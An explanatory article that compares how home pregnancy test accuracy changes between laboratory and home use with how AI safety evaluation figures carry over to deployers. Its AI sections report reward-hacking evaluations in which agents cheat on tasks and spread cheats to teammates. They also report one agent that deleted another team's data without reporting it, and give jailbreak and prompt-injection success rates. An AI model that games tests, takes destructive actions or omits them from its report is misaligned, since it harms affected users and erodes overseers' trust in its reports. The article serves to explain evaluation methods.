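# Home pregnancy tests in the laboratory and at home, and whether AI safety evaluations lose accuracy in the same way

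## What do a pregnancy test and an AI safety evaluation each measure?

A home pregnancy test is a strip that shows a coloured line when urine contains enough of a hormone that the body makes in pregnancy. An AI safety evaluation is a set procedure that measures how often an AI model does something harmful or unwanted, or whether it is capable of something dangerous. Specialists develop both and publish figures for them, and other people then depend on those figures, such as a woman testing at home or a company that builds somebody else's model into its customer service. An often-repeated claim is that pregnancy tests are 97% accurate when technicians use them and 75% accurate when consumers do. Whether AI safety evaluations also lose accuracy when they pass from experts to users depends first on what each kind of test measures.

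### The hormone and the strip

The cells that will become the placenta start to produce the hormone, human chorionic gonadotropin (hCG), when the embryo implants in the wall of the womb. *Epidemiology Branch*, a page of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, puts implantation at six to twelve days after conception. Before implantation, no blood or urine test can detect the pregnancy. Afterwards the hCG level rises exponentially, from below 1 to above 150,000 international units per litre (IU/L), according to *Jointly modelling longitudinally measured urinary human chorionic gonadotrophin and early pregnancy outcomes*, a study in which women trying to conceive collected urine every morning.

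*Evidence-based pregnancy testing in clinical trials* (Morse, Calvert and colleagues, 2018) reports that home kits typically need 20 to 25 IU/L to show a positive result. A laboratory blood test that measures the amount of hormone can detect about 2 IU/L. Suppose a woman's urine holds 10 IU/L this morning and the level doubles every two days. If she uses the same kind of kit with the same technique each time, and the kit needs 25 IU/L, it will be negative today, negative in two days (at 20) and positive the day after (at 28).

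The right day to test is also hard to know. Instructions usually count from the missed period, but the timing of ovulation and implantation varies, and Morse and colleagues say only that most home tests can detect more than half of pregnancies by the day the period is due. Manufacturers commonly claim 99% accuracy at about that date. *Feasibility of continuous distal body temperature for passive, early pregnancy detection* cites independent studies that found most kits far less accurate. It adds that roughly a third of women have irregular or long cycles, so they can only guess when their period is due.

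The strip works with antibodies, proteins that bind to one particular kind of molecule. Urine soaks along it and picks up loose antibodies carrying coloured specks, often tiny gold particles. These antibodies attach to any hCG present. Further along, a line of fixed antibodies binds another part of the hCG molecule, and the specks collect there in a visible band. A control line beyond it catches the coloured antibodies whether or not they carry hCG, so its band shows only that the urine has flowed the whole way. Two bands mean a positive result, and the control band alone means a negative one. If the control band is missing, the test is invalid. The first generation of these tests used mixed antibodies that also bound luteinising hormone, which is chemically similar to hCG and surges at ovulation. *From Cereal Grains to Immunochemistry* (Lis, 2023) recounts that this produced false positives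 until manufacturers switched to antibodies of a single, more selective type.

The strip detects hCG, which is not quite the same as detecting pregnancy. *Effective authentication of Placenta Hominis* reports that six of ten samples of a traditional medicine made from human placenta tested positive on ordinary pregnancy test strips. Very early pregnancy loss is more relevant to most users. Morse and colleagues estimate that 15% to 20% of conceptions end this way, by about the time the next period is due. In such a case, the strip correctly detects the hormone, but the woman turns out to have no continuing pregnancy.

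### Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy

Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy all describe how well a yes-or-no test performs, and people often quote one as if it were another. A pregnancy test might give a positive result for 75 of 100 pregnant women and a negative result for 95 of 100 women who are not pregnant. Its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it reports as positive, would be 75%. Its specificity, the share of negative cases it reports as negative, would be 95%. Its accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, would be 85% (170 of 200).

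Sensitivity and specificity each concern one group of women, so the size of the other group does not affect them. Accuracy depends on the mix. If *p* is the share of women who are pregnant, then accuracy equals *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity, and the same kit can earn quite different figures:

| Women tested | Pregnant women caught | Other women cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
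| 100 pregnant, 100 not | 75 | 95 | 85% |
| 20 pregnant, 180 not | 15 | 171 | 93% |
| 180 pregnant, 20 not | 135 | 19 | 77% |

A woman holding a negative strip wants to know how likely it is that the result is right. In the evenly mixed group, the kit gives 120 negatives, of which 95 are correct, or 79%. Morse and colleagues surveyed 39 people who design or oversee clinical trials, where a missed pregnancy can expose an embryo to an untried drug. The respondents rated the probability that a negative result is right above every other property of a test.

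In package leaflets, "sensitivity" often means the lowest concentration of hCG that the strip can detect. Morse and colleagues point out that some makers take that to be the level at which half of all samples turn positive, and others the level at which all of them do. Two kits with "25 IU/L" on the box may therefore perform differently. From here on, sensitivity means the share of positive cases caught.

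### The parts of an AI safety evaluation

A test that measures cheating is a good example of an AI safety evaluation. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and according to NIST, the US standards agency, a carelessly designed task lets a model earn the reward through a loophole. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* at the start of December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) cheat on ordinary work.

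Every such evaluation takes a particular version of a model, with its standing instructions, tools and any filters around it, and gives it prompts or tasks. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios across 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The repeats are necessary because a model often behaves differently when given the same task again. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

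A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, has to decide whether this was cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, graded cheating on programming problems with tests hidden from the model, an AI judge, and a check for tampering with the test files. The AI judge did very well on unambiguous cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, cautions that both AI judges and human inspectors can be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect their use.

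The last part is the reported rate. Gray Swan defines its rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, at 62.8%.

Sensitivity and specificity also apply to an AI safety evaluation, but they describe its grader. A pregnancy test sorts women into two groups, and it later becomes clear which results were right. An evaluation estimates how often a behaviour occurs, using a grader to sort the individual runs. The reported rate equals the true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity). If the grader has the same 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity as the kit above, a model that cheats in 4% of runs will get a reported rate of 7.8%, more than half of it false alarms.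 A model that never cheats will get 5%. When the behaviour is rare, even a small shortfall in specificity can produce more false alarms than correct detections. A reported rate as low as 0.8% is good evidence that the grader seldom flagged an honest run as cheating, but it doesn't show how many cheating runs the grader missed.

### Applying the number to another product

An average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences between them. A model that cheats about 4% of the time in every scenario averages 4%, and so does a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. If a company wants to use Claude Fable 5.2 to maintain its software and expects it to cheat at the average rate of 4.1%, that estimate could be far too low if its work resembles a scenario where the model cheats often. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so the company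 can at least look for the one nearest to its own work.

The percentages also carry considerable statistical uncertainty. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same 4.1%, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is clearly real, but the order of models with similar percentages is much less certain.

A failure rate also depends on how many attempts it covers. For attempts to extract help with chemical weapons, Gray Swan reports a 1.4% chance that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards break within one attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one in a series of fifteen would succeed about 19% of the time. For attacks that hide hostile instructions in material the model reads, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives a 94.3% chance that Nvidia's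 Nemotron 3.5 Super VL breaks at least once over fifteen different attacks. That figure is not directly comparable to a single-attempt rate.

Two tests of "cheating" may also count different acts. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated. A Chinese account of the test, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), puts the rates between 7.8% and 14.1%, with GPT-5.4 the highest at 67 cases in 475 runs. AISI counted attempts, including searching the internet for a ready-made solution or attacking a system outside the exercise. OpenAI's progress between the two models may explain some of the drop from 14.1% to Gray Swan's 0.8%, but the tasks and the definition of cheating also changed.

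A model's cheating rate can change with the difficulty of the task and the environment it works in. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants, and that simple steps to close loopholes in the environment cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on agents that share their work. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when they had no teammates' work to look at. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. These agents worked under conditions that invited cheating, so the percentages do not apply to an office, but they suggest that a cheating rate is not a fixed property of a model.

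### Where an expert's result and a user's can part

Between the expert's figure and the user's experience, four things can change.

| What changes | Home pregnancy test | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | A technician or the woman herself carries out the test | An evaluator's staff or a deployer's engineers run the tasks |
| The thing tested | A laboratory sample, or the woman's own urine on the day she chooses | The model as the evaluator set it up, or the finished product |
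| The reader of the result | A trained eye, an untrained eye or a device | The evaluator's grader or a different one, and then whoever interprets the rate |
| The outcome in use | What the woman does once she has an answer | What happens when people use the product |

A deployer is an organisation that builds a model into a product or service, usually without having trained it. The operator effect is the change in a result caused only by who carries out the test. To measure it, a researcher has to change only the person, keeping the same kit and urine for a pregnancy test, or the same evaluation and model for an AI safety evaluation. A woman who follows every instruction but tests three days too early will get a false negative, but this is not an operator effect, because a technician testing the same urine would get one too.

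*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the models tested differed from the public product. AISI warns that the results do not reflect performance where safeguards are on, as in public deployment. Switching them off is sensible if the aim is to learn what the models are capable of. But the expert's figure may then overstate the danger from the public product, whereas the worry about pregnancy tests is that the expert's figure overstates the kit's accuracy.

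The reader of a test strip can change while the rest of the test stays the same. *2SLOD-HCG* describes efforts to replace expensive strip-reading devices with a phone camera and image recognition, so a device, a phone or a person might read the same strip. A person reading the strip may also want a particular result. Morse and colleagues advise against letting trial participants test themselves at home, partly because a participant who wants to stay in the trial may read a doubtful line as negative.

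The person who relies on a home pregnancy test's published accuracy figure is also the person who runs the test. With AI, these can be different people, so asking whether safety evaluations lose accuracy outside expert hands can mean two things. It can mean that deployers, who have less training than specialists, run evaluations themselves and get worse results. Or it can mean that deployers and users rely on experts' results without running any evaluations, although the experts tested a model that was set up differently and for other purposes.

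The second situation seems to be the more common one. Faisal notes that most public safety data comes from developers' own tests. A company that builds on GPT-6.2, for example, can consult OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the model's biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities and its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI are also expanding their work with outside evaluators, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to developers. It keeps its test items private to prevent them from leaking into training data, so a deployer cannot repeat the cheating test even if it has the staff. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch, in the interview that InternetUA carries, that the tracker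 is for users such as a third party that hosts an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) for its employees and wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default.

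## Where do the 97% and 75% figures come from?

Encyclopedias cite a 1998 review for the claim that home pregnancy tests are 97% accurate when technicians use them and 75% accurate when consumers do. Both numbers appear in the review, the first as 97.4%, but they measure different things, and nobody measured a fall from one to the other. The 75% is a sensitivity (the share of pregnancies caught), and the reviewers compared it with the sensitivity that volunteers achieved, not technicians. The 97.4% very probably began as an average of what manufacturers claimed for three kits on sale in the 1980s.

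### The 1998 review

Bastian, Nanda and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnostic efficiency of home pregnancy test kits*, pooled five earlier studies that covered 16 kits. They searched for English-language articles from 1966 to 1996 and found 55. They excluded 45 that were themselves reviews or did not compare a home kit with a laboratory test, and five more for reasons such as too small a sample or a lack of non-pregnant women. They also asked manufacturers for their unpublished trials, without success.

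In three of the five remaining studies, volunteers tested urine that the investigators had collected. The pooled sensitivity was 0.91, so the kits missed about 9 in 100 pregnancies. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that are plausible given the data) was 0.84 to 0.96. In the other two studies, women collected and tested their own urine. The pooled sensitivity was 0.75, with an interval of 0.64 to 0.85, so the kits missed about 25 in 100 pregnancies.

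Both figures are sensitivities, not accuracies. A sensitivity of 75% would mean an accuracy of 75% only if every woman tested was pregnant or the specificity was also 75%. A later review, *Self-testing for pregnancy* (Kennedy, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), correctly repeats both numbers as sensitivities.

The volunteers and the patients also tested different urine. If the patients tested earlier in pregnancy than the women who had supplied the investigators' samples, they would have got more false negatives however well they followed the instructions. Bastian and colleagues attribute the missed pregnancies mainly to testing too early and to mistakes in carrying out the test. The drop from 91% to 75% therefore combines the effect of who did the test with the effect of which urine they tested, and the pooled figures are not enough to separate the two. The kits may have differed too, since the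 figures came from separate studies.

It is also uncertain whether volunteers generally do better than patients. In a French study from 1993, which the reviewers left out for lack of data, 638 inexperienced volunteers tried the 11 best kits on urine handed out to them. They read 230 of 478 positive samples as negative. Bastian and colleagues print the sensitivity as 48%, but that is the share the volunteers missed, so the sensitivity was 52%. These volunteers did far worse than the patients in the pooled studies. If the French results had been included, the gap between volunteers and patients would have looked smaller.

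### The effectiveness score

Sensitivity alone is a poor guide to a test's accuracy, because a test that always read positive would catch every pregnancy. Bastian and colleagues therefore calculated an effectiveness score, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number. The measure comes from a 1995 article by Hasselblad and Hedges, and Hasselblad also co-wrote the review with Bastian.

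In a simple model, each woman's urine produces a reaction of some strength, and whoever reads the test calls it positive if the reaction is above a certain cut-off. The reactions of women who are not pregnant form one bell-shaped curve, and those of pregnant women form another, further up the scale. The score is the distance between the middles of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of a curve's spread. The larger the distance, the less the curves overlap.

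A yes-or-no kit does not record the strength of a reaction, so the distance has to come from sensitivity and specificity. The calculation uses the logit of a proportion *x*, which is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), the logarithm of its odds. Suppose both curves are logistic, a shape close to the normal curve, with a scale of one. Put the middle of the non-pregnant curve at 0, the middle of the pregnant curve at *m* and the cut-off at *c*. Then:

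- logit(specificity) = *c*
- logit(sensitivity) = *m* − *c*

Adding the two removes the cut-off and leaves *m*, the distance between the curves. A logistic curve of this scale has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81, and dividing *m* by that gives the score:

effectiveness score = (√3/π) × [logit(sensitivity) + logit(specificity)]

Usefully, the score does not depend on the cut-off. A woman who counts every faint line as positive will catch more pregnancies and raise more false alarms than one who waits for a bold line, but both will get the same score if the underlying reactions are the same.

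A test with 71% sensitivity and 71% specificity scores 1.0, and one with 94% for both scores 3.0. Bastian and colleagues consider a test that scores 1.0 or less unable to tell pregnant from non-pregnant women, and one with a score approaching 3.0 highly efficient. The pooled score was 2.75 (interval 2.3 to 3.2) in the studies with volunteers and 0.82 (0.4 to 1.2) in the studies of women testing their own urine.

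The score of 0.82 is easy to mistake for a percentage. *How Accurate are Home Pregnancy Tests?* (Buch, 2009), a summary for emergency doctors, correctly lists the sensitivity of 0.75 and the score of 0.82 in a table. But the commentary below the table reports "a mean sensitivity of 82%" for patients, apparently taken from the score.

The reviewers give no pooled specificity, but it can be calculated by solving the formula for specificity. For the volunteers, 2.75 × 1.81 is 4.99. Subtracting 2.31, the logit of 0.91, leaves 2.67, the logit of about 0.94. For the women testing themselves, 0.82 × 1.81 is 1.49. Subtracting 1.10, the logit of 0.75, leaves 0.39, the logit of about 0.60. If this last figure is taken literally, 40 of every 100 non-pregnant women who tested themselves would have got a false positive, and overall accuracy would be between 60% and 75%, whatever proportion of the women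 were pregnant.

These specificities are only rough estimates. The reviewers pooled the sensitivities and the scores separately, and a score calculated from the average sensitivity need not equal the average of the studies' scores. The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain. *Meta-analytic methods for diagnostic test accuracy* (1995) warns that pooling sensitivity and specificity separately can bias the estimates, and here the specificity was not measured directly. With the sensitivity held at 0.75, the implied specificity ranges from 0.41 to 0.75 across the confidence interval for the patients' score.

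But missed pregnancies alone can hardly explain such a low score, because a kit with 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity would score 2.2. False positives were probably common in those two studies too, although the popular version of the claim leaves them out.

### The origin of 97.4%

Bastian and colleagues mention technicians only in the review's conclusions, where they write that kits used by experienced technicians have proved almost as accurate as professional laboratory testing, and add "97.4%" in brackets. This figure is not a result of their own pooling, which had no group of technicians. They cite an earlier study for it, and elsewhere cite the same study for the poor performance of kits when consumers use them. That study is also one of the five they pooled.

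A paper by Mary Doshi, a researcher at Marquette University in Milwaukee, fits that description. *Accuracy of consumer performed in-home tests for early pregnancy detection* (Doshi, 1986) compared women's results at home with "the 97.4 per cent average of manufacturer claims". The reviewers very probably took the figure from Doshi and described it wrongly, though another study of consumers might by coincidence have measured exactly 97.4% among technicians.

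Reports from the time support this reading. The Los Angeles Times article *Home Pregnancy Tests Questioned* also gives 97.4% as the average of the makers' claims, which ranged from 96% to 99% for the three kits. Three years later, *Home Testing Devices* (1989), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, gave the makers' average as 97%, a rounded figure.

At least one maker's claim did not come from technicians' results, as the reviewers' wording implies. Warner-Lambert, the maker of e.p.t., told the Los Angeles Times that its claim of 99% rested on studies of as many as 400 women, who had used the kit at a doctor's office or at home with little help beyond the leaflet. An average that includes this claim does not measure only technicians' accuracy. Some other makers' claims may have come from technicians' results. The Office of Inspector General examined the instructions for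 six home pregnancy tests and found that only two disclosed the accuracy that consumers had achieved in trials. All six gave the higher laboratory figure more prominence or gave no other figure.

If Doshi's paper is the one the reviewers cite, it would also be one of the two studies behind the 75%, because her volunteers tested their own urine. The reviewers would then have used the makers' claims that she set out to question as the technicians' result, and her own data as part of the consumers' result.

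### Doshi's 109 women

Doshi gave each of 109 women one of three kits: e.p.t., Daisy 2 or Answer. According to the Los Angeles Times, she recruited them from private doctors' offices and public health clinics. More than half had a college education and 10% had not finished high school. Each woman tested herself at home using only the printed instructions, then had a laboratory pregnancy test to check the result.

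The kits worked by forming a visible ring in a test tube, unlike the strips sold today. The reaction could take up to two hours, and the tube had to stay still throughout.

The home results were right 77.1% of the time, which corresponds to 84 of 109 women. By brand, accuracy was 83.3% for e.p.t., 75% for Daisy 2 and 72.9% for Answer. The timing of the test seemed to matter more than the brand. The percentages for early and later testers fit the following counts, and exact confidence intervals calculated from those counts stand beside them:

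| When the woman tested | Right results | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to nine days after the missed period | 19 of 29 | 65.5% | 45.7% to about 82% |
| More than nine days after | 65 of 80 | 81.3% | about 71% to 89.1% |

The intervals overlap, so the study alone is weak evidence that timing has an effect, though there are good biological reasons to expect one.

In the study's most quoted result, Doshi writes in the abstract that kit accuracy "ranged from 45.7 per cent to 89.1 per cent" and calls this a 95% confidence interval. The two numbers match the table's lower limit for the early testers and upper limit for the later ones. They are the outer ends of two separate intervals, and no group of women or brand of kit in the study had an accuracy as low as 45.7% or as high as 89.1%.

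Readers still took 46% and 89% for actual results. The Office of Inspector General told Congress that kit accuracy ranged from 46% to 89%. The Los Angeles Times subtracted the same two numbers from 100 and opened its story with error rates of 11% to more than 54% for the three kits, although the brand figures further down show errors of only 17% to 27%.

Doshi's abstract also gives a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 83%, and reports that 83% of positive results and 56% of negative results were right. Together, these four percentages imply that about 60% of the women were pregnant and that the accuracy was about 67%, not 77%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the accuracy would be 77% only if about 22% of the women were pregnant, and then fewer than half of the positive results would have been right.

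The likeliest explanation is that the four percentages describe only the early testers, whose accuracy was 65.5%. No set of whole numbers adding up to 109 women reproduces all four, but this table of 30 women does:

| | Pregnant | Not pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 10 | 2 |
| Negative result | 8 | 10 |

Thirty is one more than the 29 early testers that the accuracy figure suggests, so the fit is close but not perfect. The paper's title also fits this explanation, because it refers to early detection. If this explanation is right, the sensitivity of 56% applies to women who tested within nine days of a missed period, and quoting it for home testing in general would understate how well the kits work.

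### What the makers and the FDA replied

Warner-Lambert's vice president for clinical research, Joseph Clark, told the Los Angeles Times that Doshi had apparently used a version of e.p.t. that the company no longer made. He said the replacement was "essentially foolproof". The newspaper found both versions still widely on sale in Los Angeles, so the older kit's results still mattered to buyers, though they could not show how accurate the new kit was.

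Clark also objected that the study was too small to give reliable results for any one kit. He was right about ranking the brands. The 83.3% for e.p.t. corresponds to 30 of 36 women, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 67% to 94%. But even the top of that range is below the 99% that Warner-Lambert claimed for the old version.

The newspaper asked whether the company's own studies might be skewed because they relied on women who had sought medical care, and Clark conceded that this was a "good question". Doshi had also recruited at doctors' offices and clinics, so the same doubt applies there. Women who rely on a home test and never see a doctor might do better or worse than the women in either set of studies.

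Ortho Pharmaceutical, the maker of Daisy 2, insisted that its test was 98% accurate for positive results and 100% accurate for negative ones "if used correctly". Doshi's results do not contradict this, because Ortho was describing correct use and she measured the results women got at home, whether or not they used the kit correctly. Carter-Wallace, which made Answer, did not respond.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the kits, published a letter objecting to the study in the same journal. Its scientist Wendy Johnson told the Los Angeles Times that Doshi's findings conflicted with the manufacturers' data and with the agency's own laboratory evaluations. She also complained that Doshi had presented the manufacturers' accuracy rates as official FDA data. If so, the 97.4% figure had been wrongly credited to the FDA well before the 1998 review linked it to technicians.

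However, the agency had never tested the kits under home conditions, so even sound laboratory evaluations could not show how well consumers would do. Johnson acknowledged this when she said of the home that "the quality control is not there". She added that the FDA had not received many complaints about accuracy, but that consumers might not know where to complain.

### The comparison closest to like for like

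Doshi came close to isolating the effect of who performs the test. *Doctors Warn Women*, a United Press International report in the Los Angeles Times, describes how she divided each woman's urine, left half for the woman to test at home, and took the other half to her laboratory. The same kits were right about 92% of the time in the laboratory.

The Office of Inspector General cites another study, published by Hicks and Iosefsohn in 1989, in which lay people tested urine samples with two home kits and technologists tested the same samples with professional products. About 9% of the lay results with one kit and 12% with the other differed from the technologists' results. Some of those differences may have come from the home kits themselves and might have occurred even if technologists had used them.

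| Comparison | Same kit? | Same urine? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' claims and Doshi's women at home | Same brands | No | Accuracy of 97.4% and 77.1% |
| Volunteers and patients in Bastian and colleagues | Not necessarily | No | Sensitivity of 91% and 75% |
| Technologists and lay people in Hicks and Iosefsohn | No | Yes | About 9% and 12% of results differed |
| Doshi's laboratory and her women at home | Yes | Yes | Accuracy of about 92% and 77.1% |

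Doshi's split samples therefore give the best of these estimates, a gap of about 15 percentage points in accuracy. Laboratory results were right for about 100 of the 109 women (92%), compared with 84 at home. Early testing cannot explain the difference, because each sample contained the same amount of hormone in both places.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation. With those counts, the laboratory was right for at most 25 women whose home result was wrong, and wrong for at most 9 whose home result was right. Even if both numbers were that high, which is the case least favourable to a real difference, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

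But the setting changed as well as the person doing the test. Vibration and temperature easily upset these ring tests, so an experienced technician working in a bathroom might also have lost some accuracy. The women also had a personal interest in the result, which Doshi thought could bias their reading of it. The 15-point gap therefore reflects everything that differed between her laboratory and a woman's home, not only training.

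Even in the laboratory, the kits fell about 5 percentage points short of the makers' 97.4%. Consumers' mistakes did not contribute to this gap. The makers may have tested fewer women so early in pregnancy, or their claims may have been too high.

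## Why do untrained users get worse results, and do newer kits prevent it?

A woman can get a wrong result because she tests too early, skips a step, misreads a faint line or sees the answer she hopes for. She can also do everything right and still get a wrong result because the embryo implants late or the kit needs more hormone than it should. The best newer kits have almost eliminated misreading, but they cannot detect a pregnancy before the hormone is present. Many cheaper kits still produce faint lines that untrained readers often miss.

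### Testing too early

The hCG level rises so steeply in early pregnancy that testing two or three days earlier or later can change the result. *Strips of Hope* (Gnoth and Johnson, 2014), a review of home pregnancy tests, gives the level in urine for each day of pregnancy, based on about 100 women. The last column below shows what these figures imply for a kit that turns positive at exactly 25 IU/L.

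| Day of pregnancy | Median hCG (IU/L) | Range for the middle 80% of women | Pregnancies the kit would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 4 to 27 | A little over 10% |
| 11 | 25 | 9 to 58 | About 50% |
| 12 | 48 | 16 to 94 | Between 50% and 90% |
| 13 | 75 | 29 to 197 | More than 90% |

A woman who thinks she is on day 13 but is really on day 10 will probably get a false negative, and this mistake is easy to make. Gnoth and Johnson cite research in which only 32% of women had regular cycles and were certain when their last period began. Women asked for that date also named the 15th of the month 2.5 times as often as expected by chance, which suggests many were guessing.

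Some makers encourage early testing, so it is not always the user's mistake. HealthDay's *False Results?* describes a box of First Response, a leading American brand, whose front advertised testing four days earlier than any other home test. According to the back of the box, 48% of pregnant women who test three days before their period is due get a false negative.

Some pregnancies are undetectable even on the day the period is due. Allen Wilcox of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences led a study of 221 women who were trying to conceive. According to HealthDay (2001), 136 pregnancies followed, and the researchers could not detect 14 of them (10%) on the first day of the missed period. Their laboratory test was about 100 times as sensitive as the best kits in shops, so the cause was late implantation rather than a weak test. The 10% is a share of pregnancies, although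 HealthDay describes it as the share of negative readings that were wrong. Even a perfect kit would therefore have a sensitivity of only about 90% on that day and 97% a week later.

Wilcox told HealthDay that the chance of a false negative is "at least 10 percent" when a woman uses a kit exactly as the package recommends.

This is hard to reconcile with the usual claim of 99% accuracy from the day of the expected period. Gnoth and Johnson defend the claim for kits that always detect 25 IU/L, because in their data only about 2% of pregnancies are below that level on that day. The disagreement may come from how researchers count the days. Gnoth and Johnson report that hormone levels vary widely when researchers count from the last period, and that counting from the hormone surge that triggers ovulation removes most of the variation. Most women testing at home can count only from their last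 period, so Wilcox's figure is probably closer to what they can expect.

### Kits that need too much hormone

Many kits have also not been sensitive enough to do what their makers advertised. Cole, Khanlian and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of home pregnancy tests at the time of missed menses*, estimated that a kit has to detect 12.5 IU/L to catch 95% of pregnancies at the time of the missed period. They tested 18 brands, six times each, at five concentrations from 0 to 100 IU/L, and only one brand could detect 12.5 IU/L.

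Even that brand passed only because the researchers counted faint lines. Buch gives the results for clear and faint lines separately, and the percentages correspond to these numbers of brands:

| hCG in the sample | Brands with a clear positive | Brands with at least a faint positive |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 IU/L | 0 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| 25 IU/L | 0 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| 50 IU/L | 4 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| 100 IU/L | 8 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

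The other three brands also turned positive at 100 IU/L if the researchers waited longer than the instructions recommended. A user who followed the instructions would have thrown them away too soon. Cole and colleagues estimated that a kit that needs 100 IU/L would detect only about 16% of pregnancies at the time of the missed period.

The researchers made these samples by adding manufactured hCG to urine from women who were not pregnant, so the samples differed slightly from a pregnant woman's urine. In early pregnancy, much of the hormone is a variant with larger sugar chains. Buch summarises a 2001 study of 15 kits in which 11 detected this variant and only six detected it as well as they detected hCG overall. Some brands might therefore do even worse on urine from women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

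Gnoth and Johnson ran a smaller check on nine kits sold in Germany, with three technicians reading the results. Two Cyclotest kits, with claimed detection limits of 25 and 12 IU/L, detected 50 IU/L in only one of six tests between them. The check used only three tests per concentration, and Johnson works for SPD, the company behind the rival brand Clearblue. But training users will not help if a kit stays negative at twice its claimed limit.

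Hospital staff can also get false negatives because of a kit's chemistry. Washington University's *Flaw in many home pregnancy tests can return false negative results* describes how a fragment of the hormone can occupy one of the strip's antibodies without binding to the coloured one, so no line appears even though the woman is pregnant. The researchers tested 11 common hospital kits, and the worst gave false negatives in 5% of pregnant women's samples. Gnoth and Johnson note that this happens in the later stages of pregnancy, when the fragment is plentiful, so waiting longer would not prevent it.

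### Skipped steps and unclear instructions

Most early users did not follow the instructions completely. In *Home pregnancy testing kits*, Valanis and Perlman (1982) studied 144 pregnant women at three health care settings and found that 41 of them (28.5%) had used a home kit. Only 32% of the users reported following every instruction, and the false-negative rate was 24.3%.

In 1986 the Los Angeles Times reversed that last figure and reported that 32% of users had failed to follow the directions completely. The correct share is 68%. The newspaper also reported a false-positive rate of 21%, which is impossible in a study where every woman was pregnant. The study's false-negative rate was 33% for women who tested less than nine days after their period was due and 21% for those who tested later.

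The percentages fit a total of 37 results, with false negatives for 3 of 9 early testers and 6 of 28 later ones. These numbers are too small to show that early testing made a difference, but they suggest that most departures from the instructions were harmless. If about 25 of the 37 women left out or changed something, and only nine got a wrong answer, then at least 16 got the right answer anyway.

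Valanis and Perlman may also have undercounted the false negatives. They found their subjects through clinics and doctors, so they would have missed any woman who believed a negative result and had not yet sought care.

A 1993 French study by Daviaud and colleagues provides stronger evidence that users have trouble with the kits themselves. Volunteers recognised only 52% of positive samples. The researchers supplied the urine and gave the volunteers the 11 best of the 27 kits they examined, so mistimed testing cannot explain the misses and poor kits are unlikely to explain most of them. According to Gnoth and Johnson, the misses occurred mainly because women of every socioeconomic group had difficulty understanding the instructions and so misread the results.

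When users miss nearly half of the positive samples, the instructions are a more likely cause than carelessness. Gnoth and Johnson also cite an evaluation of 16 home pregnancy tests in which none of the instructions rated highly against plain-language guidelines. Some leaflets were misleading about what a result meant. According to HealthDay, Wilcox's team found one that told a woman with a negative result that she was "NOT PREGNANT", although a negative result on the first day of a missed period doesn't rule out pregnancy.

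### Conditions at home

The first home kit went on sale in 1976 with a test tube and a holder with a mirror, because the user had to read the result from the bottom of the tube. Vibration could spoil the ring tests in Doshi's study, and makers warned that reading the result too soon or using urine from later in the day, when the hormone is usually more dilute, could do the same. Doshi told the Los Angeles Times that soap and foreign particles could also interfere. In the same article, Ernest Scher, a Maryland obstetrician, pointed out that most bathrooms have no timers or temperature controls.

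Modern strips remove much of this difficulty, since most give a result within about five minutes and need no test tube. Users can still make mistakes when collecting the urine. *Recommendations for validation testing of home pregnancy tests (HPTs) in Europe* (Sturgeon, Butler and colleagues, 2021) describes three main formats. A strip is a bare piece of test material that the user dips into a container of urine up to a marked line. A cassette is a flat plastic case onto which she drops a set amount of urine with a pipette. A midstream stick has an absorbent tip that she can hold in the urine stream.

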